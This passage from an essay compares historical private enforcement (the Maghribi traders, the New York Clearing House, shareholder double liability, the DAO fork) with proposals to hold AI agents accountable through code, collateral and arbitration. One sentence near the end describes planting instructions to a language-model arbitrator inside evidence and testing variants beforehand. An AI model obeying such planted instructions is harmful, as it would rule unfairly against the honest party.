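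Greif's model explains why merchants who haven't lost anything themselves would join the boycott. Suppose an agent can steal 100 gold coins. If he has a good name, stealing would lose him the work he expects from other merchants, which is worth 80 coins to him. Continued work for his present employer then has to be worth only a little over 20 coins to keep him honest. A known cheat has no other work to lose, so his job would have to be worth over 100. Honest agents are cheaper to employ, so merchants avoid cheats out of self-interest.

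Nearly all the evidence comes from letters and other papers that survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. One set concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) quotes his complaints that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. A historian whom Greif cites concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. Exclusion could clearly hurt a trader, but the harm could continue after he had been cleared.

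Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, object that the traders made formal partnership contracts and took disputes to Jewish courts, and that Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In the published version, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders also formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally. Greif answers that he never denied that courts existed, and that the works his critics cite contain only four court disputes about agents' conduct. He thinks courts mostly supported the boycott, for example by making cheating public.

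Later research is compatible with both views. Goldberg (2012), in a book on the same merchants, describes them using gossip and legal mechanisms together. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 letters and found that the traders formed clusters, with a few strong ties between the clusters. News of cheating could travel along those ties without every trader having to write to every other. Bernstein concludes that such a network might have supported trade with little or no help from public courts, but does not show that it did. I think the letters are good evidence that traders relied mostly on reputation in everyday business, but we can't learn from them how long that would have lasted if no court had existed.

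The arrangement ended in the twelfth century, when Egypt's rulers forced the Maghribis out of long-distance trade and the group merged into the wider Jewish community.

AI providers could face a similar boycott, and news of cheating would travel much faster today. But a household that leaves a dishonest provider costs it only $60 a year, whereas a Maghribi merchant could withhold work that an agent depended on for a living. Banks or card networks would therefore have to carry out the boycott together, and a provider in Abūn's position would need some way to appeal.

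### Banks that guaranteed one another

American banks built a more formal system in 1854, when banks in New York City founded the New York Clearing House to settle each other's checks in one place every day. A bank that failed before settling could leave the others with a large loss, so the members had good reason to watch one another. The Clearing House could examine any member and demand securities as protection. It could also expel a bank, and the public would see expulsion as a sign that the bank no longer deserved credit.

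*How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) describes how the Clearing House handled five panics between 1873 and 1907. Its main tool was the loan certificate. Suppose a member bank owed the others 1 million dollars at the day's settlement and had sound loans but little cash. It could pledge securities worth at least 1.33 million to a committee and receive 1 million in certificates, which the other banks accepted instead of cash. If the bank then failed and its securities fell short, all the members shared the loss, so for the length of the panic they were in effect one bank.

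The Clearing House also stopped publishing figures for individual banks, so that depositors couldn't pick out the weakest and run on it. In the three worst panics, the banks suspended cash withdrawals. Depositors could still pay with certified checks, which the member banks jointly guaranteed, but these traded below face value. When $1 in cash cost $1.05 in checks, a household with $20,000 in the bank could have exchanged it for about $19,050 in cash.

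Few banks failed after the panics, and the Clearing House lost nothing on its certificates. Issuing them seems to have been enough to prevent widespread runs in 1884 and 1890, but not in 1873, 1893 or 1907. *Close but not a central bank* finds from borrowing records that the large New York banks acted somewhat like a central bank in the two milder panics and less so in the severe ones.

Secrecy calmed depositors, but it also kept them from learning about their banks' problems. In November 1881, after rumours about the Tradesmen's National Bank, a Clearing House committee examined it and told the newspapers that it was "entirely sound". Five days later, the committee recorded in its minutes that it disapproved of the bank's weak assets and large loans to its own officers. The committee warned the officers that disaster would follow unless they reformed. The members made their public statements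 to protect themselves.

The system also protected only its members. When the Knickerbocker Trust, a non-member, faced heavy withdrawals in October 1907, a bank asked the Clearing House to lend to the trust. According to Federal Reserve History's *The Panic of 1907*, the Clearing House refused because it reserved its resources for members. The financier J.P. Morgan had someone inspect the trust's books, but there wasn't time to tell whether it was solvent, so he refused too. Humpage (2023), in *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure*, calls the severity of the panic the proximate reason for the Federal Reserve's creation and describes the Clearing House's response as slow, discriminatory and insufficient.

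Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, but it wasn't yet operating when the next crisis came in 1914. Banks used emergency currency issued under a federal law, and most historians credit it with getting them through. *Liquidity Provision during the Crisis of 1914* adds that the private certificates may still have been an important source of liquidity in New York.

### Shareholders who could lose twice

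Bank owners also backed deposits with their own money. From the 1860s until 1937, a shareholder in a failed national bank could lose the investment and then owe the bank's creditors as much again. This "double liability" gave owners a reason to close a weak bank while it could still repay everyone. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) reports that more than 40% of the national banks chartered in this period closed voluntarily. Researchers have taken this as a sign that the rule worked, although banks also close voluntarily for other reasons.

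It did less for depositors once a bank had failed. The officials who wound up failed banks demanded $181 million from shareholders and collected $95 million, or 52%. Some owners had transferred their shares to associates with no money. Depositors and other uninsured creditors got back 63% of what the banks owed them, and 16% of that money came from shareholders. At those rates, the household would have recovered $12,600 of its $20,000, including about $2,000 from shareholders.

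*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compared American states with and without double liability laws and found that the laws reduced risk-taking but didn't guarantee stability in times of widespread distress. Congress let banks drop double liability after creating federal deposit insurance, which protected small depositors better.

All of these arrangements relied on institutions. The Clearing House had a constitution, examiners and the power to expel members, and the Maghribis, if Greif is right, had a shared rule about whom to hire. The state was also always involved to some degree. Congress imposed double liability, and federal officials and courts collected the money. The Clearing House's members included federally chartered banks, and in a panic depositors wanted government-backed cash. The history supports the claim that private organisations can do much of the policing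 and compensating themselves, at least when they can choose their members and courts can take the cases they can't handle.

### Proof instead of trust

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, went further in 2008 and proposed replacing trusted third parties with cryptographic proof. Without some safeguard, the owner of digital money could copy it and spend it twice. A bank prevents this by keeping the official record of who has what. Nakamoto's design keeps that record on a blockchain instead. The computers that maintain it add payments in batches called blocks, which take a lot of computation to produce, and they accept whichever version of the record took the most computation to produce.

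A thief who wants to erase his own payment has to produce a rival version of the record and overtake everyone else's. If he controls a tenth of the computing power and is six blocks behind, his chance of ever catching up is (0.1/0.9)^6, or about one in 531,000. If he controls more than half, he will catch up eventually. So the system can work without a trusted record-keeper only if no single party controls most of the computing power.

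The proof establishes who holds which coins but not who ought to hold them. Nakamoto wanted payments to be practically impossible to reverse, because reversible payments require a mediator and expose sellers to fraud by buyers. A household whose agent has just paid a forged invoice would want to reverse the payment.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents. An agent can't be shamed into keeping its word, jailed or meaningfully fined, so Xu concludes that its accountability has to come from code. Suppose one agent hires another to run a computation. The first puts the payment into a smart contract, and the second submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work. The contract then checks the proof and releases the money, serving as the agreement, the escrow and the court.

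Letting a program release payment makes sense for some jobs, if a program can also check the work. Xu gives the example of an agent that pays a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model. No court could hear a dispute over that sum, and the two agents' owners might live in countries whose courts don't cooperate.

The argument is weaker as a general case against institutions. Xu proposes that agents post deposits, which they forfeit if they do harm. But losing a deposit deters software no more than a fine does unless someone has built the software to protect the deposit, and Xu accepts that machines have no drive for prosperity of their own. The loss falls on whoever supplied the money, and a court can usually make that person or company pay too. Xu recommends making the agent's human sponsor liable at first and moving gradually towards insurance and deposits. The proposal also includes independent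 auditors and "designated safety entities" that can halt an agent's transactions, so it still needs people with authority over agents.

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, starts from the view that agents need institutions and proposes building them on a blockchain. One body would set the rules for a job, another would carry it out, and a third would check the result and refer disputes to a "Judicial DAO" (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that makes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain. Ruan acknowledges that it is still unclear when everyone involved would accept such a group's rulings. Ruan's foundation also promotes the token that would run the system, so readers have reason for some caution about the claim that the world needs such a system.

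### What people did after the DAO theft

The 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, is the best test of whether code can be the final authority. The fund's contract sent out money before it updated the recipient's balance. The attacker used a program that made another withdrawal each time a payment arrived, so the contract kept paying from a balance it had not yet reduced. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued on that basis that the money was now rightfully his.

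Another rule in the code prevented him from withdrawing the money for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could claim refunds. In an informal poll weighted by holdings of Ethereum's currency, about 87% of the votes favoured the change, though only a small fraction of holders took part. Most of the network switched in July 2016. A minority kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

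Nobody had broken the cryptography, and the contract had run exactly as written. People decided that a transfer the code allowed was still theft, which is the kind of decision a court makes. They did this without a state, which counts in favour of private order. They also let those who disagreed leave with their own copy of the ledger, which a court cannot do.

But they had no agreed procedure for deciding which losses to reverse, and size evidently mattered. The fund had held about a seventh of all Ethereum currency. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a piece of shared code, which froze about 514,000 units in other people's wallets. The owners asked for a similar rescue and didn't get it, and a household that lost 500 dollars would have no chance of getting one.

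### The oracle problem

When a smart contract depends on a report that a roof is finished, programmers call the source of that report an oracle. Cryptography can prove who sent the report and that nobody has altered it, but not that the roof is actually finished. Xu treats this as an open research problem, because existing oracles depend on people or trusted companies to supply the facts.

One response is to use several reporters and follow the majority. If five reporters each judge the roof correctly 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If all five rely on the same photograph from the builder, they will tend to be wrong together, and the majority may be no more accurate than a single reporter. Five independent inspections would also cost a large part of the 1,900 dollars spent on the repair.

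Another response is to make reporters stake money and reward those who vote with the majority. This rewards them for predicting how others will vote, which is usually but not always the same as telling the truth. In March 2025 the prediction market Polymarket paid out on a bet that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although Ukraine hadn't yet done so. Token holders had decided the result by vote, and one of them reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket agreed that the outcome was not what its users had expected but gave no refunds.

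The problem is much smaller for most of the household's bills. The bank can sign a statement that it sent 140 dollars to the electricity company, the company can sign a receipt, and a contract can check both signatures. The household still has to trust the bank and the company to report honestly, but it already does. The signatures don't prove that the company read the meter correctly, so somebody might have to check the meter in person.

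### Agents as legal persons

If an agent could own property and appear in court, the household could sue it for its mistakes. The law already treats companies as persons for these purposes, and it could do the same for an agent with a bank balance. This would help if the agent's provider went bankrupt, because the provider's creditors couldn't take money that belonged to the agent. But a trust account could also protect the money from creditors, without making the agent a legal person.

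Owners might use the agent's separate legal status to protect themselves from liability. A provider could deliberately make its agents judgment proof by setting up each one as a legal person with 500 dollars and collecting its earnings every evening. If one of them sent the household's 20,000 dollars to a thief, the household could win its case and recover only 500.

Taxi owners in New York long ago began dividing their fleets among small companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued the man behind ten such companies, each of which owned only two cabs and carried the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court held in 1966 that dividing the fleet was not enough by itself to make him personally liable. The judges thought the legislature should raise the insurance requirement if it was too low. Personhood for agents would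 likewise protect users only if a legislature required each agent to hold enough money or insurance, and someone checked that it did.

Legislatures have mostly been unwilling to make AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because they thought it would let manufacturers escape liability. The Commission didn't pursue it, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person.

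There may be a way around such laws. Wyoming has let DAOs register as companies since 2021, and it allows smart contracts to manage them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that ordinary American company law already permits something close to personhood for software. Someone could set up a company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. It is unclear whether courts would accept this. Even if they did, this form of personhood would still depend on a state to register the company.

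### Four jobs that software may be unable to do

The sceptic can now make a more specific argument that some of a bank's backing has no technical substitute:

1. Paying more than someone has pledged requires another party's assets.
2. Compelling the unwilling requires authority.
3. Settling disputes that nobody foresaw requires a judgment that people accept.
4. Stopping a general panic requires a lender that can create money.

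Full collateral is the natural answer to the claim about payment. If the provider locks up as much money as its agent could lose, nobody has to pay more than the pledge. Collateral also avoids the trouble officials had collecting from shareholders, because the money is already there. But if the agent has access to the whole 20,000 dollars, the provider would have to lock up that much for each household. If the provider could otherwise earn 10% on that money, locking it up would cost 2,000 dollars a year, more than twice the 860 dollars the savings earn at 4.3%. With the 500-dollar monthly cap, the cost falls to 50 dollars a year if the household reports losses within the month, and some households might pay that.

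Even then, the collateral fully covers only the money that leaves the account, and the harm from a lapsed car insurance policy could be far greater. No provider can lock up enough to cover every possible consequence, so beyond some point the household needs an insurer, a parent company or a public fund.

Instant reversal would still require compulsion. If payments stay reversible for 30 days, the household can take back the 1,900 dollars without the builder's consent. Borrowing that amount for the month at 10% a year costs the builder about 16 dollars. But a dishonest household could have its roof repaired and then take the money back. To prevent that, someone has to decide which reversals are justified, and the decision has to bind both sides. Reversal also works only on money that is still in the system. It can't make a provider hand over its contract with a partner bank or delete a family's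 medical bills from its servers.

However, the authority doesn't have to be a state's. The Clearing House could make a bank open its books by threatening to expel it. That threat works only on parties who want to stay in the group, not on a thief who has already left with the money or a provider that is about to close anyway.

Narrow tasks reduce the need for judgment. If the agent may only pay the amount on a signed electricity bill, there is little to argue about. The parties could agree in advance to let a language model decide any remaining disputes, with the disputed money in escrow so that the loser can't refuse to pay. Suppose the model decides wrongly 5% of the time and a human hearing costs 300 dollars. On a 140-dollar bill, the model's mistakes cost 7 dollars on average, far less than the hearing. The hearing becomes cheaper only when more than 6,000 dollars is in dispute, even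 if human judges are never wrong.

So automated arbitration may well replace human judgment for most of the household's disputes. But a party could plant instructions to the model in the evidence, as fraudsters do in invoices, and could privately test many versions first. Limiting an agent to narrow tasks also removes much of the reason for having one, since a standing order can already pay a fixed bill. And someone still has to enforce any ruling that goes beyond the escrow. Kleros, a blockchain service that pays randomly chosen jurors to vote on disputes, supplied the decision in a Mexican rent case, but the landlord then needed a court to enforce it, which the court did in 2021.

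The Clearing House is the best counterexample to the claim about panics, since its members created a kind of money. This money was enough in two of five panics. In the others, depositors had to wait for cash or accept less than the face value of their checks. The public would accept the members' joint promise at full value only if it believed that the members as a group were solvent, and people doubted that in a severe panic.

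A bank could also avoid runs by holding all its deposits in cash and lending nothing. Depositors would pay for storage instead of earning interest, and borrowers would need to find money elsewhere. Issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, similarly promise to hold a dollar of safe assets for each token. In March 2023 the issuer of USDC, one of the largest stablecoins, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were stuck in Silicon Valley Bank. The token fell below 90 cents and recovered after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

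However, an agent that only pays bills doesn't need such a lender. If every user of a provider cancelled on the same day, the provider might collapse, but the users' money would still be in their own banks. The claim about panics matters only if the agent keeps the household's 20,000 dollars in a wallet or a stablecoin, where no central bank has promised to help.
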